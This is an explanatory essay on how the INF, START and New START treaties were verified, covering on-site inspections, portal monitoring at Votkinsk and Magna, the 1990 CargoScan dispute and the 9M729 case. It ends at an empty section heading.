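Time magazine reported that some hard-liners had seen the inspection demand as a way to make the Soviet Union reject a treaty, and that the FBI, the CIA and some allies resisted it because Moscow might accept it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told the magazine that "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be" if Soviet inspectors used the same right.

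The Nixon administration had probably done something similar in the SALT talks of 1970, when it offered to ban MIRVed missiles, but only with on-site inspection, including visits to Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites. Baker and colleagues think the offer relieved pressure at home for a ban without much risk that Moscow would accept it, though they acknowledge that the motives are open to interpretation.

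But there is evidence that some officials in 1987 meant what they proposed. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States, as the more open society, had more to learn from access than the Soviet Union did. The administration delayed the proposal to hear the objections of allies, especially West Germany, which it would not have needed to do if it had only wanted the Soviet Union to refuse. It also continued to seek inspections of suspected sites in the START talks, where the two sides planned to limit missiles instead of banning them. In a December 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), the arms control adviser Paul Nitze said that Moscow had agreed to these inspections in principle. By then American officials knew that the Soviet Union might well accept, so repeating the demand would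 have been risky if they were bluffing.

Mendelsohn was exaggerating when he said that nobody had thought about the drawbacks. Four years earlier, the Pentagon had paid for a study of Soviet inspections at Pershing bases. Days after the March proposal, Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked in the Los Angeles Times (1987) whether the benefits of a permanent Soviet presence would outweigh the risk of espionage.

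The evidence that the administration as a whole wanted the Soviets to refuse is weak, since it rests mainly on the reported motives of some hard-liners. The evidence that officials expected to bargain is stronger. In March, few of them thought the Kremlin would accept every detail of the package. As long as full acceptance seemed unlikely, the agencies could treat Soviet visits to their sites as hypothetical and put off deciding what they would tolerate. Perle probably wanted the inspections, others probably wanted a talking point, and the government seems to have adopted the proposal without choosing between these aims.

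Soviet demands for access grew between April and July, and Gorbachev accepted the global ban in July. Both changes came before the August decision, so the timing does not show how much the ban mattered. The officials who explained the decision at the time put the objections of the agencies and allies first.

### Inspections at listed sites only

The final treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at specified places where the two sides kept, or had kept, the banned missiles and their equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* states that the inspections were also designed to protect "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities". The treaty put the Votkinsk plant and an American plant in Utah under portal monitoring.

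Baker and colleagues had described three ways to cheat: hiding extra missiles at a declared base, hiding them nearby but using the base for repairs, and keeping a secret force with its own support. Inspections at listed sites could catch the first and make the second harder. To detect a separate force, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence.

Nitze admitted in his December speech that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of one, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same access was not in American interests.

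The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20 missiles, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many it might have left out. According to a New York City Tribune article of February 1988 in the same CIA file, the CIA had estimated 550 to 600 before the declaration and then raised its figure to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft estimate for the whole government was 950. If that was right, the Soviet Union had left out 300 missiles, which could carry 900 warheads. The article reported that most major internal assessments found only a "very small capability" to discover mobile missiles that Moscow wanted to hide. It relied on unnamed sources and was plainly hostile to the treaty, but a Christian Science Monitor article in the file also describes the disagreement between the two agencies.

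The administration answered that hidden missiles would lose their military value. Nitze argued that the Soviet Union could not test them, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. American negotiators had at first opposed a Soviet proposal to destroy missiles by launching them, because the launches could serve as tests and the flight data might help keep a secret stock reliable. They eventually allowed up to 100 such launches in the treaty's first six months, with no telemetry except what was needed for safety.

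The SS-20 was already tested, so a hidden stock might have stayed usable for some years. But the Soviet Union had less reason to hide missiles than the number it might have hidden would suggest. Carlucci had acknowledged that it could aim its new SS-25s, which the treaty allowed, at the same targets in Western Europe.

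## How INF inspections worked, from missile bases to the factory gate

The INF Treaty confined inspectors to listed sites, so verification began with the lists. In a memorandum accompanying the treaty, each government told the other how many of the banned missiles, launchers and support equipment items it had on 1 November 1987, and where they were. The memorandum also gave the size and weight of every type, and a diagram of each site showing the boundary within which inspectors could work. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) required both sides to update the figures when the treaty took effect and every six months after that.

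They also reported changes between updates. A government had to give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles. After moving a missile between sites, it had 48 hours to report the journey, including the missile's location at least once every four days along the way. These reports went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices in Washington and Moscow with a permanent satellite link. An inspector arriving at a base therefore had a recent figure to check.

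According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the updated lists covered 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites in the United States and five West European countries. Some accounts give 133 Soviet sites because the first list double-counted some places where several facilities shared a site.

### The first sixty days

In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would send American inspectors abroad and escort Soviet ones. Its first head was General Roland Lajoie, a former military attaché in Moscow. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk from the first year of inspections, Lajoie described 20 teams of ten people. A military officer led each team, usually with a civilian deputy who knew the Soviet Union. The others included two linguists, soldiers from the Pershing and cruise missile units that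 the treaty was abolishing, and analysts from other government agencies. On the Soviet side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre in the Defence Ministry did the same work under General Vladimir Medvedev.

Baseline inspections, which checked the opening lists against what was on the ground, ran from 1 July to 29 August 1988. American teams covered 129 Soviet sites in 114 inspections, nearly two a day, beginning with Kelley's visit to Rechitsa. Soviet teams made 31 inspections, and the two sides together recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. These figures come from the agency's official history, by Joseph Harahan, which is available from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

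Richter found that the results generally confirmed the lists. Tamara McKenna, a US Coast Guard linguist who took part in 34 inspections, had expected a more formal reception and was surprised at how hard the Soviet hosts worked to show the Americans everything. This is good evidence about the listed sites, but it is no evidence about missiles that might have been somewhere else. Lajoie acknowledged this limit when he called national technical means "by far the more crucial capability".

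Inspectors also needed measurements of a genuine SS-20 that did not depend on Moscow's declarations. Commander John Williams of the US Navy took a special team to six Soviet sites to measure one missile of every type. The Americans chose each missile at random from a group of at least eight to twelve, so that the Soviets could not prepare a misleading specimen. Soviet officials first objected that the SS-20 became unstable outside its climate-controlled canister and never left it. They eventually agreed to take a missile out and separate its two stages, which the Americans weighed and measured with their own equipment. American inspectors then used these figures as their standard, and a Soviet team measured the American missiles in the same way.

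### Destroying the missiles

Teams of up to 20 inspectors watched the missiles' destruction. In August 1988 Lajoie led one team to Kapustin Yar, a test range near Volgograd, where Soviet crews had opened both ends of an SS-20's canister so the Americans could confirm what was inside. When it began to rain, several inspectors stepped into the canister to stay dry. Lajoie reflected that four years earlier, as an attaché, he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the range.

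The Soviet Union launched 72 of its SS-20s, unarmed, in the treaty's first six months and blew up the other 582. The US Army bolted Pershing motors to a stand, burned off their fuel and crushed the casings. The Air Force sawed its cruise missiles in half. Before destroying the missiles, crews removed the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, which each country kept.

By May 1991 both sides had destroyed every missile on their lists, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 654 SS-20s and 957 shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s among the Soviet missiles. The American missiles were 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 Pershing IAs.

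Once a base no longer had its missiles or their support structures, the other side could make a close-out inspection within 60 days of the scheduled closing date. The host could then use the base for something else. One site in Czechoslovakia was reportedly to become a sanatorium, and several SS-20 bases were converted for the SS-25, which the treaty permitted.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors checked | American inspections by June 1994 | Soviet or Russian inspections by June 1994 |
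|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The opening lists | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | That a site had ended all banned activity | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Listed sites, including closed ones | 105 | 105 |

*Source: On-Site Inspection Agency. Its baseline figures are slightly higher than those in its official history.*

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Both used their full quotas, which is why their totals in 1994 were identical. Coverage was still unequal, because 20 visits a year could reach about 15 per cent of the listed Soviet sites but about 65 per cent of the American ones.

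### A short-notice visit, hour by hour

Washington had to notify Moscow at least 16 hours before an American team landed there. For a team arriving at noon on a Monday, notice was due by eight o'clock on Sunday evening. Moscow had an hour to acknowledge the notice, which did not name the site. The team could have up to ten members, at least two of whom had to speak Russian.

Soviet escorts met the plane and examined the team's equipment. The team leader had to name the inspection site between four and 24 hours after arrival. If the leader named it at four o'clock on Monday afternoon, the base had until five to stop all banned missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment from leaving. The Soviet side chose the route and transport but had to get the team there within nine hours of the naming, by one on Tuesday morning.

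On arrival, the escorts told the team how many treaty items were at the base and handed over a diagram showing where the items were. The safety briefing and other preliminaries could take no more than an hour. The team could then work for 24 hours, until 2 a.m. on Wednesday, and for up to eight more hours if the escorts agreed.

The inspectors usually began by sealing off the site. They could patrol its boundary, stand at its exits and stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. They could divide into groups of two or more and compare what they found with the diagram. If the host declared that a large container held a missile of a banned type, and the container was too small to hold two, the inspectors could only look at the outside and measure it. If the host said it held no missile, they could weigh it or look inside.

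If something remained unclear, the inspectors could ask the escorts to explain or photograph it. The team leader had two hours after the inspection to give the escorts a report in English and Russian, with the numbers the team had seen, its measurements and any photographs. The host could add comments. Both sides then signed the report and each kept a copy.

The report had to be factual, and the inspectors' government, not the inspectors, judged whether the host had kept the treaty. This probably made the visits calmer. A team that found a puzzling object could record it without accusing anyone and leave the argument to diplomats on the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty created to resolve such questions.

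Inspections were weakest in the hour between inspectors naming a site and traffic there stopping. Staff hiding a few launchers at a base might have driven them out in that time, and they would have known since the day before that inspectors were coming to some site in the country. To remove more, they would have had to send a column of heavy trucks onto the roads, where satellites might detect it, and find somewhere else to keep the launchers. The short warning was therefore a better safeguard against a large illegal stock at a listed base than against one or two missiles.

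### The factory at Votkinsk

Short-notice inspections did not cover missile factories. To check that the Soviet Union had stopped making SS-20s, the United States stationed inspectors permanently outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25.

FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains why American inspectors could not identify SS-20s leaving the plant just by looking. The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, their canisters were close in size and weight, and they left in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's. An inspector who could see the stages could tell the missiles apart, but the stages were inside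 a closed canister inside a railcar.

The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk for as long as 13 years, but they could not enter the plant. According to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army arrived with the first team on 2 July 1988, and the team began watching the gate and walking the 4.7-kilometre perimeter that day. The inspectors worked in pairs around the clock. A few military officers ran the inspection site, and most of the others were civilians from an American contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

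The treaty required the plant to send every vehicle that could hold an SS-20, or its longest stage, through one gate with one road and one railway line. Sensors watched the two other exits. Before a large shipment reached the gate, the Soviet side had to declare whether it contained a missile. The inspectors then worked through a series of checks:

1. They measured the vehicle, and let it go if it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20.
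2. If the vehicle was large enough but the Soviet side said that it held no missile, they could look inside. The Soviet side had to show that any large container or covered object was harmless.
3. If the Soviet side declared a missile, they could measure and weigh the canister and make an image of its contents, but could not take the missile out.
4. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside.

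In the first year, inspectors did most of this work by hand. They climbed into the railcars with measuring tapes, and Lajoie noted that even with a canister open it was hard to see past the third stage to the second. By June 1989 they had television cameras, sensors in the ground, and infrared devices that traced the outline of a passing vehicle and compared it with an SS-20's.

Eight openings a year would have deterred large-scale cheating but could easily have missed a single missile. Suppose that the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten of them were disguised SS-20s. If the inspectors opened eight canisters at random, they would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one missile was an SS-20, the chance would be 10 per cent, whereas an imaging machine could check all 80 missiles.

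In May 1988 the Soviet side promised that nothing between the size of an SS-20 without its front section and the size of an SS-20 canister would leave the Votkinsk plant, and the United States agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister. Read literally, these terms would have let separate SS-20 stages leave without inspection. But Votkinsk assembled motors and canisters made at other factories, so a government that wanted secret SS-20s could have sent the parts to a different plant. Lajoie conceded that the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans lived was perhaps not the most likely place to cheat.

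### CargoScan and the dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was a large X-ray machine. A cable pulled the railcar through it, and inspectors used the image to find the length and diameter of the stages inside. They did not have to take the missile apart or learn how its guidance worked. The armed forces fitted the warhead later, so the image could not reveal its design either.

The machine could still show more than stage lengths. Lajoie said the X-rays would pass through the railcar, the canister and "even through a portion of the missile", which would expose an SS-20 hidden inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to care how the machine worked and what happened to the images. According to FAS, Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before anyone could use it. A December 1989 memorandum settled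 which equipment the inspectors could use, but the two sides still disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready.

In February 1990 the Americans declared that it was. Soviet officials raised questions about storing images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), an American inspector at the site, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the officials worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images would show.

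On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it, and their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. By agreement, crews moved the railcar into a building in the American compound, where both sides watched it while their governments talked.

It stayed there for eight days. Two American newspaper columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander, who was there, denied this in an account written 25 years later to celebrate cooperation. He wrote that the guards carried rifles but never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the two groups threw a foam football around. The delay worried the plant's managers because the Defence Ministry fined them for late deliveries, and they asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

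On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile, and asked them to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which matched an SS-25. The missile left without a scan. According to FAS, two more missiles left the same day over American objections, after the inspectors had checked the railcars by hand.

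Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on what the official history calls "technical and operational steps" to address Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to do. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning every departing missile.

Both sides had a case, because the treaty plainly gave the United States the right to make images but also required the two governments to agree on how inspectors would use their equipment. According to Lifflander, the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity", not a violation. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still covered it in its 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance. The right to open a canister made the dispute less dangerous, because the Americans could confirm that the first missile was legal while they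 argued about the machine, although they had weaker evidence for the other two missiles.

### The Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States had no factory making a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. To reciprocate, it let Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The plant was part of a larger complex that still made other motors, so the Americans put a double fence around the Pershing section.

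Colonel Anatoly Samarin's team reached Utah on 2 July 1988 but waited until after the Independence Day holiday to start work. The inspectors patrolled the fence and watched every vehicle leaving the plant. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered or left each week, according to FAS. Any load large enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II had to stop at the Soviet inspection area, where the inspectors used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether it was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The two sides later cut the length threshold to 3.25 metres. The Soviet Union eventually installed scales for road and rail vehicles, but did not use an imaging machine.

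Moscow probably had much less to learn at Magna than Washington had at Votkinsk, because no plant in the United States was still sending out missiles that could hide a Pershing II. But Magna also gave Moscow a way to influence how its own inspectors were treated. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up conditions in Utah, and the American commanders sometimes flew to Utah to check. Each side knew that when it built housing for inspectors or refused them a trip, its own inspectors might soon be treated the same way.

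Local people invited the Soviet inspectors to speak at clubs and attend sports events. The team leader chose which invitations to accept, American escorts went along, and visits to private homes were forbidden. At Votkinsk, 30 Americans lived on about two and a half acres. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and that the Soviet side often refused. When they went out, they had escorts. Even so, some inspectors married women whom the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired as interpreters, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

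### Counting warheads by their neutrons

The resemblance between the two missiles caused a second problem at SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. A canister on a launcher might contain a permitted SS-25 or an SS-20. Unlike the canisters leaving the factory, those at a base held armed missiles, with three warheads on an SS-20 and one on an SS-25.

The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, and fast ones can pass through the wall of a canister. An inspector with a detector outside could therefore measure the missile's neutron emissions without seeing a warhead. But a reading alone would mean little, because warheads of different designs emit different amounts. To calculate what each missile should emit, the Americans would have needed secret details of both designs.

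The two sides avoided this by agreeing on benchmarks in advance. In the summer of 1989 Commander Williams took a team to one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and measured the neutrons from missiles that both sides knew to be genuine. The Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister's reading with the benchmark. The missile passed if the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, as FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

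A margin of 50 per cent allowed for ordinary variation. If the warheads had been alike, the three on an SS-20 would have emitted about three times as much radiation as the one on an SS-25, far outside the margin. A cheating state might have used shielding to lower an SS-20's reading to that of an SS-25, so the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings. One opening would probably have missed a single disguised missile at a large base, but the host could not know in advance which canister the inspectors would choose.

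The INF Treaty gave the Americans no right to enter SS-25 bases that had never held SS-20s, but they could ask the Soviet Union to display the missiles there for satellites to photograph. Within six hours of a request, the Soviets had to open the roofs of the base's launcher shelters and move the missiles and launchers into the open, then leave them there until 12 hours after the request. Each side could make six such requests a year, for no more than three years. Satellite images could show how many launchers were at a base, but not which missile was in a canister.

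### What the hosts kept hidden

A size rule was the main protection for secrets at a missile base. Inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or crate only if it could hold the smallest item they were allowed to search for. On Soviet territory, the items they could search for included the first stage of an SS-12, which was more than four metres long. A host could therefore keep a safe, an office or a small laboratory shut. If a space was large enough but its door was too narrow for a missile, the host could show inspectors that the door was too narrow instead of letting them in.

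The rules on cameras went further than the Pentagon's consultants had suggested in 1983. The inspectors brought instant cameras that produced two prints, one for each side, but only the escorts could take the pictures. At a former missile base now used for another purpose, the escorts also made all the measurements.

The escorts checked all equipment at the airport for any function the inspection did not require. Under FAS's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, if the inspectors could not convince their hosts that a device was harmless, it stayed away from the site, and both sides wrote down their views for their governments. Between visits, equipment stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could enter alone. This protected the host from hidden sensors and the inspectors from tampering.

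Each government could also reject individual inspectors before they came. The five West European countries with listed American sites sent their own escorts with the Soviet teams. Lajoie found that these countries had slightly different ideas of what "full escort" meant, and the agency had to work out a consistent approach.

Inspectors still picked up collateral information under these rules. The treaty barred them from disclosing what they saw without their own government's permission, but that government was the one the host most wanted to keep secrets from. Richter writes that the baseline inspections taught both sides a good deal about each other's forces, operations and doctrines. The clearest case was the SS-25, which the treaty did not limit. Americans nevertheless measured its stages, X-rayed it and recorded the neutrons from its warhead. Lajoie remarked that they were "poking around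 a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty about shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had accepted this so that it could keep assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk.

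## What START added, what the inspections achieved and how they ended

American inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a missile as an SS-25 once they had seen three stages in its canister. The INF Treaty did not limit SS-25s, but START did. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991. After it came into force in December 1994, every SS-25 leaving the plant counted towards a ceiling, as did those that had left before the inspectors arrived.

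### Counting missiles that both sides could keep

START allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs instead of banning the missiles, so seeing an SS-25 couldn't show a violation unless inspectors also knew how many others Moscow had. Moscow had two types of mobile ICBM, the SS-25, which carried one warhead, and the SS-24, which travelled by rail and carried ten. American officials worried about "breakout", meaning that Moscow might secretly store extra missiles and then quickly add them to its force or use them to reload launchers during a war.

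Under START, the two sides therefore tracked each mobile missile from the factory to its destruction. Every missile had a serial number, called a "unique identifier", which both sides kept in a shared database. The Congressional Research Service explains that inspectors could read the number on a missile at a base and check that the missile belonged there. An undeclared missile had no entry, so if it was brought to a declared base for repairs, inspectors might find it at their next short-notice visit.

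This worked only if the list was complete. American inspectors counted new missiles as they left Votkinsk and a plant at Pavlograd, in Ukraine, that assembled the SS-24. The United States again had no matching factory, since it had never deployed a mobile ICBM. To persuade Moscow to accept the monitoring, the United States classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and let inspectors watch the plant at Promontory, Utah, that made the missile's first stage.

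The treaty also limited each side to 250 spare mobile ICBMs and 110 spare launchers for them. A government had to give 24 hours' notice before moving a mobile launcher and its missile to another site. If it sent launchers out on an exercise, it had to report the start within 18 hours and the end within eight, and the other side could then inspect the missiles that came back. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side could ask the other seven times a year to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open, where its satellites could see them.

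START let both sides keep their mobile missiles hard to find. Its ban on concealment did not apply to ordinary cover at ICBM bases. In a crisis, either side could declare an "operational dispersal", scatter its forces and suspend almost the whole verification system. Mauricio Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that neither government would accept limits on such dispersals. Inspectors could therefore check how many mobile missiles a country had in peacetime without knowing where they would be in a war.

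A determined government could still have built missiles at a secret plant and kept them away from every declared base, as the Congressional Research Service concedes, but it would also have had to support them in secret.

### Warheads and suspect sites

Most of START's twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition extended INF practice. Inspectors checked the initial data, later updates, new bases, closed bases and destroyed weapons. At exhibitions, each side showed the other its missiles and bombers so that inspectors could confirm their dimensions and learn to tell similar types apart, such as bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles and those that could not.

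START introduced warhead inspections, in which inspectors could have a deployed missile opened and count its re-entry vehicles. They could do this up to ten times a year, and no more than twice at any one base. Lowenthal had doubted in 1982 that governments would allow such inspections. Soft covers over the re-entry vehicles made them tolerable, because inspectors could count the shapes underneath without seeing the design.

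Suppose 10 missiles out of 200 carried too many warheads, and inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile on each of their ten visits a year. They would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year, and about 79 per cent over three years. If only one missile was overloaded, the chance would be 5 per cent a year, but that missile would add only a few warheads to a force of thousands.

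START also revived suspect-site inspections, which Washington had dropped from the INF talks in August 1987, but in a much weaker form. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the treaty named three such sites on each side, and visits to them counted toward the same quota of 15 a year as the checks on updated data. A "suspect site" was therefore a place that both governments had agreed on in advance, and inspectors had no automatic right to visit a warehouse that an intelligence agency had just noticed.

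### Telemetry on tape

START removed most of the discretion over encryption that SALT II had left to the testing side. In almost every test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile, a government had to broadcast all the measurements it made on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, or send it in a beam too narrow for the other side to pick up.

The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (Federation of American Scientists) also required the testing country to hand over tapes of the missile's telemetry within 65 days of each test, with a description of how the data were arranged. A country that had lost a listening post, as the United States had in Iran, could now obtain data from the part of the flight that its own receivers had missed. Each side needed equipment to play the other's tapes, so the two sides demonstrated their equipment in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January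 1993, and supplied each other with players, training and spare parts.

The protocol required the testing side to identify the readings that showed the missile's acceleration, when its stages separated, and when the bus released re-entry vehicles. The testing side did not have to say what the other readings measured. This gave the receiving side what it needed to check throw-weight and warhead numbers, while making the rest of the tape harder to exploit.

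Each side also calculated the missile's acceleration at least five times for every second of powered flight, normally to within 0.1 metres per second squared, and gave the results to the other side. For a missile that weighs 6,000 kilograms and accelerates at 50 metres per second squared, an error of 0.1 would change the estimated weight by only 12 kilograms. Analysts still had to work out the thrust themselves, and this was now the larger source of error.

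The exceptions mostly protected data from the missile's front section, which carried the warheads. Each side could encrypt this data after the section had separated, but only in tests of retired missiles and in two tests a year of one current type. A re-entry vehicle could also store readings on board while the hot gas around it blocked radio signals. If the testing side recovered that recording, it had to hand over the recording as well.

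### Fewer visits under New START

START expired on 5 December 2009. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was still in force and limited each country to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but it had no inspections and did not define a deployed warhead. Its limit applied only on 31 December 2012. The Bush administration said START's inspections would fill the gap, but even before START expired they could not have done so, because START counted warheads by a rule rather than by the number actually deployed. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

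New START, which came into force in February 2011, abandoned the rule. Each side declared how many warheads were on each missile, and inspectors checked the declaration. The treaty also extended unique identifiers from mobile ICBMs to every missile and bomber it covered. "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, combined two START visits, one to check the data and one to count warheads. "Type Two" inspections covered stored weapons and other sites. Each side could make up to ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year.

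| Purpose of the visit | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Check the opening data | Once at each declared site | Dropped, as START had supplied the data |
| Check updated data | 15 a year, shared with suspect sites | Type One or Type Two |
| Visit a suspect site | Came out of the same 15 | No separate list |
| Count warheads on a missile | 10 a year | Part of Type One |
| Check a closed site | 3 a year | Type Two |
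| Check mobile missiles after an exercise | Depended on the number of exercises | Dropped |

*Sources: Congressional Research Service; Union of Concerned Scientists.*

New START cut short-notice visits from 28 a year to 18, but American inspectors had about 35 sites to cover, down from about 70 under START, so a year's visits could reach about half the sites instead of 40 per cent. The number of warhead inspections stayed at ten, and inspectors learned more about warheads than before because they could compare what they saw with an exact figure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which favoured the treaty, argued that inspectors would collect everything they needed.

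The treaty was weaker on mobile missiles. The Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, and Russia refused to restore it. American inspectors left in December 2009, after 21 years. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that satellites could watch. Critics pointed out that Russia supplied the serial numbers itself and might give two missiles the same number, or slip extra missiles into a base among those returning from an exercise.

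American officials replied that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in Soviet times, and that 15 years of counting had left little doubt about how many existed. Any missiles hidden before START would have been old by 2010 and probably badly maintained. The reply was convincing at the time, but it depended on records that would lose value as Russia replaced its missiles.

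Sharing telemetry became mostly symbolic under New START. Russia objected that it was developing new missiles while the United States was only testing old ones, so an equal exchange would reveal more about Russia. The two sides agreed to share data from at most five launches a year. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need the data to verify the treaty, which set no limit on throw-weight. According to Baker, chief American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller recalled that some senators insisted on including telemetry because it had been so important under START.

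### What inspectors found

In New START's first 11 months, American teams carried out 16 inspections and Russian teams 17, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. *New START expires*, a page on the Uzbek website buzb.uz, puts the total number of inspections at over 300. That figure is plausible, since the two countries would have carried out about 324 if both had used their full quotas from 2011 until inspections stopped in early 2020.

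Inspectors mostly confirmed what their governments already believed. The Congressional Research Service notes that START's inspections were meant to check information from satellites and declarations, never to be an independent source. In 2001 the State Department announced that all parties had met START's final ceilings. Over the years each side raised minor complaints about how the other carried out the treaties.

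The inspections were still useful. At the factory gates, inspectors could count missiles, where analysts had previously estimated their numbers from satellite pictures. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, warned in November 2009 that when START expired the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russian forces. The inspections also reduced the temptation to assume the worst about weapons that nobody had seen up close.

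Baker examined the wider record and concluded that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had "zero known major failures". Between Washington and Moscow, those systems are the ones used for the INF Treaty, START and New START. Baker found only one accusation of serious, secret cheating under the three treaties, which concerned a Russian cruise missile, and judged that the United States had monitored that case adequately.

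The finding is accurate but proves less than it seems to. Baker acknowledges that neither country appears to have attempted the most serious violation, keeping far more weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether the system would have caught it. The inspections may have deterred Moscow from trying, or Moscow may not have wanted to. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told senators that Russia would make the Moscow Treaty's cuts with or without an agreement. The record would also look the same if a violation had stayed secret.

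The word "strongest" also matters, because weaker systems failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its original inspections concentrated on declared plants and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to sites the inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then drew up stronger agreements that let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Baker includes only this stronger system in the clean record, and describes its ability to detect a secret programme as nearly untested.

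Intelligence agencies tipped off the IAEA in three of the four countries where it investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea and Iran. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the war. INF, START and New START inspectors worked almost entirely at sites the host had declared, so Washington and Moscow also depended on intelligence for undeclared sites.

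### The 9M729

The cruise missile in Baker's one serious case was the 9M729. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing it in breach of the INF Treaty. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, the treaty's lower limit.

The evidence of the Russian missile came from satellites and other intelligence, not from inspectors. INF inspections had ended in 2001, when the 13 years allowed by the treaty ran out, and Russia began developing the missile several years later. Longer inspections would probably not have helped, because the inspectors' lists covered the bases and plants of the old missiles, and a cheating government could use other sites.

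The way Russia tested the missile made the violation hard to recognise. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first flown it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Analysts had to establish that both sets of tests used the same missile before they could show that it broke the treaty.

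According to Baker, American officials first accused Russia about five years after it began developing the missile, and Russia finished testing roughly two years later. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union had declared in 1988. American monitoring had worked by the old "adequate" standard, which required detection in time to respond.

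But the United States could not persuade Russia to give the missile up, and in August 2019 it withdrew from the INF Treaty, which ended the treaty. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the Soviet government had wanted better relations, and it admitted the violation after six years of complaints. After 2014, relations were getting worse, and better intelligence would not have changed Russia's answer.

### How access ended

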